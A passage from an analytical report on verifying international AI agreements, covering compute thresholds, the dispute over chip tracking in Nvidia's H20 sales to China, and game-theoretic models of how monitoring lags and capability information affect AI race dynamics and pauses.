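Two rival governments would also have to agree on each reduction. If they met every two years and efficiency tripled annually, the threshold would be nine times too high by each meeting. They could agree in advance on automatic cuts, but they would have to guess the rate. If they planned for a threefold yearly fall and the true rate were tenfold, the threshold would be 11 times too high after two years. Daley expects political fights over when the measure becomes obsolete, because opponents of an agreement can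 present every technical doubt as proof that nobody can verify it.

A lower threshold also doesn't deal with models that already exist. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy. Barnett doubts that a state could ever prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

Displacement happens when people move their work to places or equipment that the monitor does not cover, whereas the efficiency problem would arise even if every developer cooperated. If American chips report their location and Chinese ones don't, a Chinese company that dislikes being watched has a reason to buy the Chinese ones. This could eventually make a treaty harder to check because, as Barnett points out, tracking new chips would become much harder if production spread beyond today's handful of factories.

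A dispute that began in July 2025 offers a partial test. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market after the United States restricted its more advanced products in 2023. The US government blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, according to Deutsche Welle's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025). In May, members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, the bill on verifying the location of exported chips.

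On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the H20's security risks and hand over supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). In its statement, translated in Heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, the regulator cited the American lawmakers' demand for tracking. It also claimed that unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

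A location check, which reveals a chip's rough position, is separate from a remote shutdown, which lets an outsider disable the chip. But once a foreign government has asked for location checks, a buyer who can't inspect the chip's design can't easily rule out a remote shutdown.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, which are hidden means of access, or could be shut down remotely. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that controls built into hardware would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages and turned out to have serious flaws. Nvidia accepted monitoring software as long as it was optional and the user controlled it. The company had a commercial interest in reassuring Chinese customers, but the security risk it described is real.

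Within two weeks of the summons, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging a range of companies from using the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national-security work, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

Supporters of tracking in Congress wanted to stop smuggling, while the White House was more willing to sell. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argued that China's AI industry depended heavily on American technology and illicit purchases (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). The administration decided to allow exports of the more powerful H200 to China, with 25 per cent going to the US government, and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks opposed a bill to require export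 licences (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

### Where the legislation stands

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a version of the Chip Security Act that was milder than the Chinese regulator's statement might suggest. It did not require companies to build in tracking or remote shutdown, and it let existing security practices count, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) would accept periodic audits at the buyer's premises as one method and give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that audits need to be random or at very short notice, since a buyer who knows the date can move chips beforehand.

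The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

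By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A companion measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. In May the Senate had passed a separate bill that would give whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines collected from chip smugglers, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

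On 30 November, before Congress had acted, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). This is still software rather than a hardware control. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not said what happens to a customer who refuses, and the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That number is equivalent to 5 to 7 per cent of the H100s Nvidia was on course to ship in 2024 alone. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the number of chips covered does not measure how well the tool catches diversion, and that a chip's location does not reveal who is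 using it.

### Did tracking push China towards its own chips?

The timing gives some support to the idea. China's regulator cited the tracking proposals, and the notices against the H20 followed almost at once. If Nvidia's denial is true, the chip contained no tracker, and the proposals alone were enough to damage trust in it. The stronger warning about government work also fits a real fear of espionage or sabotage.

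But Chinese buyers had other reasons to avoid Nvidia's chips. The US government had banned the H20 and then allowed it again within about three months, which would make any customer worry about future shipments. China's relations with Nvidia were also poor before the tracking bills existed, since it had opened an antitrust investigation into the company in late 2024. The Chinese government may have used the bills to justify a policy it already wanted.

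Chinese demand for American chips also outlasted the dispute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to licensing records, the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped H200 shipments to China. Companies that can't get American chips have to find others, whether or not the American chips would have reported their location.

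No available evidence separates the effect of tracking from that of these interruptions. The tracking proposals probably helped Beijing argue for domestic chips, but unreliable supply seems at least as strong a reason to switch. The case is also an imperfect guide to a treaty, because China had no say in the design of the tracking that Congress proposed for chips sold abroad, and would have received no information about American chips in return.

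### Combining layers

Adding layers of verification does little to fix a rule that measures the wrong thing. If six independent layers all confirm that a training run used 10^24 operations, nobody has learned any more about what the resulting model can do.

The layers can support other rules, however. Baker and colleagues point out that much of the work is establishing which models, data and code a developer used, and that inspectors who know this can run whatever tests the parties have agreed on. A treaty could use compute to pick out large runs early and tests to judge the resulting models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* opposes making tests the main trigger because they can't cover every risk, and Scher and Thiergart think the science of testing models is at an early stage. Using both compute and tests would at least give inspectors a chance of noticing a dangerous model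 that needed unusually little compute, if it was large enough to be tested at all.

Layered monitoring could also reduce the harm from displacement. Inspectors could in principle fit network taps and power sensors to Chinese hardware as well as American, using devices that both sides had examined. Interviews and whistleblower programmes don't depend on the brand of chip either. But while the United States doesn't need Beijing's consent to attach conditions to the chips Nvidia exports, it can't impose conditions on Chinese chips in Chinese data centres. It would have to rely on satellites and intelligence work to monitor those until China agreed to let inspectors in.

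## How seeing a rival stop affects the choice to stop

If China let inspectors in, the inspectors might tell Washington that a Chinese laboratory had halted its largest training run. The news would take time to arrive, and nothing would force American developers to halt in response. They would weigh the possible gains from continuing against the danger, and wonder whether China's other laboratories would stop too.

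Several recent papers study this choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on other people's decisions. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from remarks by two company heads at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh ask how much of this difficulty would remain if each side could see the other stop.

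### Why perfect monitoring caps the race

Their model has two identical firms, though they note it may also apply to states such as the US and China. Both firms improve their technology at the same steady speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. While either firm keeps developing, both face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that wipes out all future profits. The hazard depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard ends and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

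A firm whose rival has already stopped should compare the growth rate of its own profit with the hazard. If continuing raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 a year and the hazard is 0.1 a year, it gains by carrying on. Once the hazard passes 0.5, it gains by stopping. Suppose the hazard has just reached that level, both firms are still racing, and each sees immediately what the other does:

1. Firm A stops.
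2. Firm B sees this at once. It would now lose more from the danger than it would gain from further progress, so it stops too.
3. The danger therefore ends as soon as A stops.
4. A can work all this out in advance, so it has no reason to go any further, and B can reason in the same way.

The race can't go past this point. A only has to know that B is watching and will act in its own interest, so it needs no promise from B.

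A capped race can still be very dangerous. Take an invented case in which the hazard starts at 0.1 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4 a year. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25. The firms reach the cap after

ln(0.5 / 0.1) / 0.4 ≈ 4.0 years

and by then there is a 63 per cent chance that the disaster has already happened. Both would do better to stop together after about 2.3 years, when the hazard reaches 0.25, because joint progress raises each firm's profit at a rate of only 0.5 − 0.25. The chance of disaster by then is 31 per cent. But at that stage a firm that saw its rival stop would carry on alone for the extra profit. Perfect monitoring doesn't help here, since the problem is that each firm still wants to win.

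### What a delay changes

Fudenberg and Koh then let the news of a stop arrive after a random delay, at a rate w, so the average detection lag is 1/w. If inspectors took three months on average to confirm a halt, w would be 4 per year. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived yet.

During the lag, the firm that stops first loses ground to its rival and still faces the danger, because the rival is still developing. If the lag is long enough, stopping first is worse than racing forever, even for a firm that would much prefer both to stop. Racing until the disaster comes is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by stopping alone. This is the worst outcome, but the same two firms might also manage to stop together.

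When each firm quickly learns that its rival has stopped, the firms no longer race endlessly, but each is tempted to stop second because the second to stop keeps the extra progress it made before hearing the news. If news travels quickly, this waiting can't last long. The extra progress is worth roughly 1/w, while every further month in which both firms race leaves both much worse off. Fudenberg and Koh prove that once monitoring is fast enough, the firms overshoot the cap by an amount of order 1/w on average, so halving an already short lag roughly halves the most they can overshoot.

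### The worked example

The paper's main numerical example has four ingredients. Firms discount the future at a rate r = 0.1, the hazard while anyone races is λ = 1, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α = 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β = 0.25. The hazard already exceeds α, so the cap is zero and both firms would want to stop immediately if they could see each other perfectly. The lowest news rate that rules out endless racing is

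rα / (λ − α + β) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1/15

If the unit of time is a year, the average lag could be as long as 15 years. This absurd-sounding figure comes from how dangerous racing is in the example, where it brings disaster after one year on average. A race that never stops is therefore worth only about 1.2 years of current profit, compared with 10 if both firms stop now. With a 15-year lag, there is only a one in 16 chance that the rival hears the news before the disaster, but the gain if it does is so large that even this chance makes stopping worthwhile. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the longest tolerable lag would fall to seven years. A less dangerous technology needs faster monitoring, because the firms have less reason to stop.

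The guarantee that limits overshooting requires much faster monitoring than the guarantee that both firms eventually stop. With the same values, the paper's general bound on overshooting applies only if the average lag is below about 20 days. With a lag of 3.65 days (w = 100), the firms would race for at most 64 days too long on average, and halving the lag lowers this maximum to 29 days. For lags between 20 days and 15 years, both firms still stop eventually in every equilibrium, but this bound doesn't limit how late they stop.

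These values also break Fudenberg and Koh's condition for this version of the model, that r should be larger than α − β. The payoffs remain finite and the thresholds can still be calculated, but the example is best read as an illustration of the mechanism, not a guide to how quickly a real inspectorate must work.

### When faster news does harm

So far each firm has been certain that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever it sees. They define trust as the belief that the rival is rational and will stop if others do, and they measure it in odds. Odds of 0.09 mean a chance of about 8 per cent.

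Two rational firms might plan to stop on the same day. Each can keep to the plan or carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped. If proof takes years, a firm that waits for it will probably bring on the disaster even though its rival was willing to stop, so it is better off taking the rival's restraint on faith. If proof takes only months, carrying on until then adds little risk and protects the firm from falling behind a fanatic. Both firms then wait for proof, so neither stops and the monitors have no stop to report.

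This table applies the paper's formulas at odds of 0.09. The payoffs are in years of current profit.

| News rate w | Stop together on the agreed day | Wait for proof while a rational rival stops | Stop first and hope that the rival follows | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

Let w be the yearly rate at which a firm gets proof that its rival has stopped. At w = 0.3, keeping to a plan to stop together is better for each firm than waiting for proof, so both can stop at the same time. At w = 1, waiting is better and the plan fails. Stopping first is still worse than racing forever, so both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. At w = 2, a rational rival would follow quickly enough to make stopping first worthwhile. The plan fails once w passes about 0.43 (an average lag of 2.3 years),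 and stopping first becomes worthwhile only above about 1.79 (a lag of about seven months). Between these two rates, faster monitoring leads to a worse result than monitoring at a rate below 0.43.

Cooperation returns above 1.79, but with one firm stopping first and the other following. It is incomplete because each firm may still hold out in the hope that the other goes first. The paper gives an upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever because of this. At odds of 0.09, that limit is about 50 per cent when w = 5, and still 30 per cent when news of a rival stopping is instant.

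This is a real objection to the idea that faster monitoring is always safer, but in the example it applies only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7 and 12 per cent. Above that range, as monitoring gets faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the plan to stop together fails. Below about 5 per cent, even instant news can't prevent endless racing. If each firm has only an 8 per cent chance of being rational, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that both are. One firm that never stops is enough to cause the disaster, so the firms would be very unlikely to avoid it even with slower monitoring.

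Trust that a rival is rational matters more here than how quickly its actions are reported. At w = 1.79 and a 50 per cent chance that the rival is rational, the chance of an endless race between two rational firms is below 1 per cent. Evidence about what a rival government wants could therefore be more useful than faster reports of what its laboratories have done.

### Slowing down instead of stopping for good

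A real laboratory that halts can start again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, allow for this by letting two firms choose any speed between zero and a maximum and change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed fraction g of that maximum. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Beyond it, the hazard rises or stays level as the gap widens, and it continues even if the firm pauses. "Pacing" means advancing at the same speed as the threshold.

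The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make an endless race as unattractive as it actually is. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing, because each does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Between that level and (1 − g)α, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

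In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. With an effective hazard of 0.9, each firm's payoff is 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. Both firms would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about alone. A firm that slows down until its rival catches up gets 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing, slightly less than if both had raced. Faster safety research would help a great deal. If g rose from ½ to 0.9, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because racing would give a firm much less advantage over one that kept pace with safety.

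The ability to restart can also hold an agreement together. Each firm paces for as long as it sees the other pacing, and if either departs from the plan, both race from then on. Economists call this strategy a grim trigger. It works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, which is harder when the most advanced systems are still inside the laboratory.

To study this, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that nobody outside a firm sees a new capability until the firm deploys it, after a lag L. A cheat can race unseen for this long and build up a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival then starts racing too, but since both are now at top speed it never closes the gap. Applying their formula to the same example, with a constant hazard and the discount rate of 3 that they use, gives the longest lag at which pacing survives:

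| Hazard beyond the safety threshold | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

The units of time are arbitrary, but raising the hazard by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, makes the tolerable lag about seven times longer. Firms that see only a moderate danger need to know about each other's internal work almost immediately, while firms that expect a severe one can tolerate a lot of secrecy.

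Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access inside a company, could shorten the lag by reporting on systems before release. In this model, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, more transparency can only help, because neither firm suspects the other of being a fanatic. But it doesn't guarantee that the firms will stop racing, since both firms racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is. The model also assumes that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. A laboratory that used an unreleased system to speed up its research would get some of the benefit and create some of the danger before deployment.

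The lag that two sides can tolerate may shrink during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the US and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. The paper argues that a pause gives rivals only a limited window. As that window shortens, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring, which may cost more than the two countries are willing to pay. Cheaper monitoring and a faster response would let them cooperate for longer.

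### A moratorium out of self-interest

The lag matters less if a state would stop whatever its rival did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at almost everything of economic value. A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. Both states lose C if the winner loses control of the technology. The chance of this is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

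With two equally capable states, a winner that takes everything, and fairly little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed, the formulas in the paper's appendix give three results:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.
- If C is above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

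Verification would be most useful in the middle range, which Roussel and colleagues call "Trust", because that is where the two states face the assurance dilemma that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe. Below this range, proof that a rival had paused would only confirm that a state could go ahead unopposed. Above it, neither state needs the proof. More uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable makes pausing easier, since a state that cuts corners is then less sure of winning. Doubling that uncertainty lowers the boundaries of the "Trust" range to about 0.8 and 2.2.

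When one state is well ahead, it may pause under some conditions while the weaker state races to overtake it. Proof that the leader had stopped wouldn't change the weaker state's choice.

Roussel and colleagues think that C, as governments see it, is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered over 30,000 signatures, as well as opinion polls and the safety institutes governments have since set up. This shows that more people are worried, but not that any government thinks losing control would be several times as bad as winning would be good. One of their examples, the American executive order on AI, is no longer in force. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. The theoretical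 result, which doesn't depend on this evidence, shows that a selfish state could rationally pause. Critics of a moratorium often deny this.

### Paying for restraint with technology

A state that is behind might also agree to stop if it gets something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the leader share some of its less advanced discoveries while the weaker state stops its own research. In their model, both states gain from ordinary AI advances, but the first to reach "transformative AI" gets a large, lasting benefit at the other's expense. The model also assumes that research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. If the leader stops sharing or the weaker state starts researching, the deal ends and both go back to following their own interests.

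Paying a rival to stay out of the race would often work less well than sharing technology with it. If the leader only paid, the gap between them would grow until the rival could no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader could then stop paying. The rival would foresee this and refuse the money. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the rival's threat to re-enter the race remains credible.

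The size of the gap also affects whether the states will make a deal. In one of the paper's examples, the deal works if the weaker state is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it would rather try to win. If it is three or more behind, the leader sees too little threat to bother sharing.

Stafford and Trager then consider cases where one side can't monitor the other. When the leader can't see whether its rival is secretly researching, the deal still holds for some parameter values, because secret research costs money and the weaker state receives the leader's older discoveries either way. Cheating is least attractive if transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are likely and costly. When the weaker state can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can instead share one advance on a fixed schedule. This version is fragile because the weaker state can't tell a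 leader that has had bad luck and has nothing left to share from one that is cheating.

Neither case shows that rivals can manage with no information. An accident during secret research exposes the cheat, so accidents partly replace inspections. Stafford and Trager also assume that a state can't make wide use of its hidden discoveries without the other side noticing. They don't report a case in which both sides cheat undetected at the same time.

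The paper's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 have the ability to make them. The treaty is better evidence for offering technology in exchange for restraint than for doing without monitoring, since those states also had to accept inspections. Some research the paper cites found that civilian nuclear help made countries more likely to seek weapons. Sharing AI methods could have a similar effect, and Washington is currently restricting China's access to chips rather than sharing technology.

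### Where the models may not fit

Most of these models have two players, but to halt development, the US or China would each have to stop several companies. Fudenberg and Koh say the argument for the cap extends to any number of firms under perfect monitoring, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it. Doubt about whether the others will stop is harder to overcome in a larger group. If ten developers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping when the others do, the chance that all ten would stop is only 35 per cent. The weakest developer might also have different payoffs from the leader, whereas both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers give the firms identical payoffs.

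The firms in the model also know exactly how dangerous the technology is. In the worked example, a firm that believed the hazard was 0.4 instead of 1 would carry on after its rival had stopped, because its profit grows at 0.5. Proof that the rival had stopped would reassure it that it was winning. A government with a similarly low estimate of the danger isn't crazy, but to a worried rival it looks like the type that never stops. Bessent's argument that American laboratories must keep their lead for safety's sake could make Washington look this way to Beijing, whatever Washington privately believes about the risk.

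The cap in *Racing to Ruin* also depends on the danger ending when development does. Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if existing systems remain dangerous. Firms then face the current hazard whether or not they stop, so its level hardly restrains them, and what matters is how much further progress would add to it. In the invented case with the four-year cap, this change means the firms never stop. Firms that already face a severe risk have little future left to protect. This version may be closer to the truth for models that people can already download, since nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model's weights is gone.

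Monitoring tools would also produce much less reliable reports than those in the models. In *Racing to Ruin*, a report that a rival has stopped is always true and covers everything the rival does. Real inspectors could miss a hidden cluster, or research that continues without large training runs. And because a real halt is reversible, inspectors would have to confirm it every month. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the cap no longer holds if firms can restart. Threats to resume could support an earlier and safer stop, but they could also keep a race going beyond the cap.

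None of the models includes a court or outside power that could punish cheating. Each side can punish it only by racing again or withdrawing its help, which may come too late if the cheater has secretly built a lead. Some proposals would add a threat to sabotage the cheater's data centres.

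## How knowing who is ahead affects risk-taking

A state that hopes to deter cheating by threatening to race again needs to know how large a lead a cheater could build, which requires information about capability. This information affects developers differently from news of a halt. A developer that learns its rival has chosen to stop loses one reason to hurry, whereas one that learns about capability can better judge its own chances of winning but has no evidence that the rival is showing restraint. Developers can also learn about capability when nobody has promised anything, through a product launch, a leaked test result or an inspector's count of chips.

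A developer has time to test its system more carefully if it learns that its rival is a year behind, but it may skip the tests if the gap is only a week. Theorists have tried to work out which reaction matters more, and their answers depend heavily on what they assume determines the winner of the race.

### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. The rules are simple:

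- Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first and wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

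Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger µ means skill matters more compared with haste. Dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, which rarely lets a weak team win when µ is 10 but often does when µ is 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues work out how much safety n teams choose in equilibrium under three information conditions. The formulas cannot exceed 1.

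| What each team knows | Safety of the winning team |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ / (en) |
| Only its own capability, c | c / (e(n − 1) + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ / e, where Δ is the leader's margin over the second team |

The last formula follows from the second team's choice. If the leader picks safety s, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning is then worth about s − Δ to the second team. If the second team stays behind, the leader's AI is worth (1 − e)s to it. The leader stays ahead only if staying behind is worth at least as much to the second team as overtaking, and the highest safety level that meets this condition is Δ/e.

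Take two teams with an enmity of 0.5. The leader's capability is 1.0 in both of these cases, and only the rival's changes:

| | Distant rival (0.6) | Close rival (0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Leader's safety if both capabilities are public | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chance of disaster | 20% | 90% |
| Leader's safety if each team knows only its own | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Chance of disaster | 33% | 33% |

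A leader that can't see its rival's progress takes the same moderate precautions whether the rival is close or far behind. If it can see that progress, it takes more precautions when the rival is far behind and almost none when the rival is close.

### The curse of too much information

To find the overall effect, Armstrong and colleagues average the risk over every combination of capabilities that chance might produce. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

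| Enmity | µ | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every case. A team that doesn't know its own strength has an even chance of winning without cutting safety, so cutting it endangers a win it might have had anyway. A team that knows it is weak would rarely win without cutting safety, so it has less to lose by doing so.

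Much of the extra danger therefore comes from teams learning about themselves, which no inspector could undo. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real researchers were close to the state of ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A company that tests its own models every week is not in that state, so monitoring moves it from the fourth column of the table to the fifth. Publicity raises the risk in four rows, leaves it unchanged in one, and lowers it from 56 to 42 per cent when enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1. The paper's abstract warns that danger grows with everything the teams know, but its results don't show this in every case.

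Making capabilities public raises the risk of disaster more when there are more teams. With an enmity of 1 and µ at 10, two teams face a 1.3 per cent chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability and a 10 per cent chance if all capabilities are public. With five teams, the chance is 0.5 per cent if capabilities are private and 22 per cent if they are public. The best of five teams is very likely to be strong, which lowers the risk as long as it can't see the others' capabilities. But the top two of five also tend to be close in capability, and they will race hard if they know it.

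### What luck changes

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this model but changed how the race ends. In the 2013 version the higher score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because research involves luck and a weaker laboratory sometimes makes the discovery first. In their model two states compete, and if k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

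exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. Two states that are equally capable and equally careful each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. If one of them gives up 0.1 of its safety, its chance rises to 55 per cent when m is 2, to 65 per cent when m is 6, and to 88 per cent when m is 20.

Solving their equations for two states that know each other's capability, with an enmity of 0.9, gives these chances of disaster:

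| Decisiveness | Equal capability | Gap of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 0% | 6% |
| m = 6 | 63% | 40% |
| m = 20 | 89% | 45% |
| No luck at all | 100% | 33% |

When luck plays a large part in the race, a state gains so little by cutting corners that even evenly matched rivals stay careful. Two states that are far apart are then slightly more dangerous than two that are level, because the weaker one takes some risks and occasionally wins. As luck matters less, it becomes much more dangerous for two states to discover that they are level.

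Secrecy is also dangerous, because a weak state that doesn't know its rival's capabilities can't tell how far behind it is. It therefore cuts safety in the hope of winning, and with luck it may succeed. If capabilities were public, it would see that this gamble was probably futile.

Revealing capabilities therefore leads states to take fewer risks if they turn out to be far apart and more if they turn out to be close. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, the first effect is larger when m is below 6, so public information is safer than private. Above 6, the second effect is larger and private information is safer.

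### Why the two results differ

Both papers find that states take the fewest risks when they know neither their own capability nor their rival's. The papers differ on what happens when states that already know their own capability also learn their rival's, because they use different rules for deciding who wins. As m grows without limit, the 2023 model becomes the 2013 model, so the earlier result is a special case in which luck plays no part.

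Now suppose luck begins to matter a little in that special case. When capabilities are public, the worst danger comes from two close rivals. A tiny cut in safety no longer settles the race between them but only improves the odds, so both quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, most of the danger comes from weak states, which change their behaviour slowly because their chances depend less on tiny cuts. As luck matters more, the race with public capabilities therefore becomes safer much faster than the race with private ones, and at some point it becomes the safer of the two.

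Even without luck, public information isn't always worse. For the values in the main simulation, the 2013 formulas give a 49 per cent chance of disaster under both conditions. With two teams, public information is safer if µ is below about 1.7 at an enmity of 0.5, or below about 1.4 at an enmity of 0.9, but it is never safer at an enmity of 1. It does most harm between bitter rivals when small leads decide the outcome and skill varies a lot.

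Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when a technology is new and nobody is sure what will work, and high when researchers are refining an existing one. They think decisiveness rose during the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the United States could forecast how long the remaining work would take.

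AI is hard to place on this scale. The next model from a leading laboratory may be a fairly predictable improvement on the last, which suggests high decisiveness. But nobody knows whether the competition will reach a point where a one-month lead decides the outcome. Governments' beliefs about this may matter as much as the truth, since a government will cut corners if it thinks a small lead is decisive. For this reason, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress could increase the danger.

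### When a close rival is less dangerous

In these models, close rivals cut corners on safety because it slows them down. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, varied how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. Narrowing the gap between two developers leads to a race to the bottom only if safety becomes much harder to achieve. Otherwise, both remain careful even when their capabilities are similar. This could happen where customers refuse to buy unsafe products, as they probably would with self-driving cars.

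A rival that is close behind may also behave differently from one that has caught up. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of competition between states, a very hostile state that is only slightly behind is willing to deploy a technology before it is safe, and the danger to everyone falls if that state catches up. A state that is less hostile or much less capable doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A report that a rival has caught up could therefore mean that the danger has fallen or that it has risen, and a government would need to know how hostile the rival was to tell which.

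Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the 2013 model. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used that model to study a promise by AI firms to donate part of any enormous profits. Suppose each firm pledges half and regards the donations as only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster. This multiplies the effective enmity by

(1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.56

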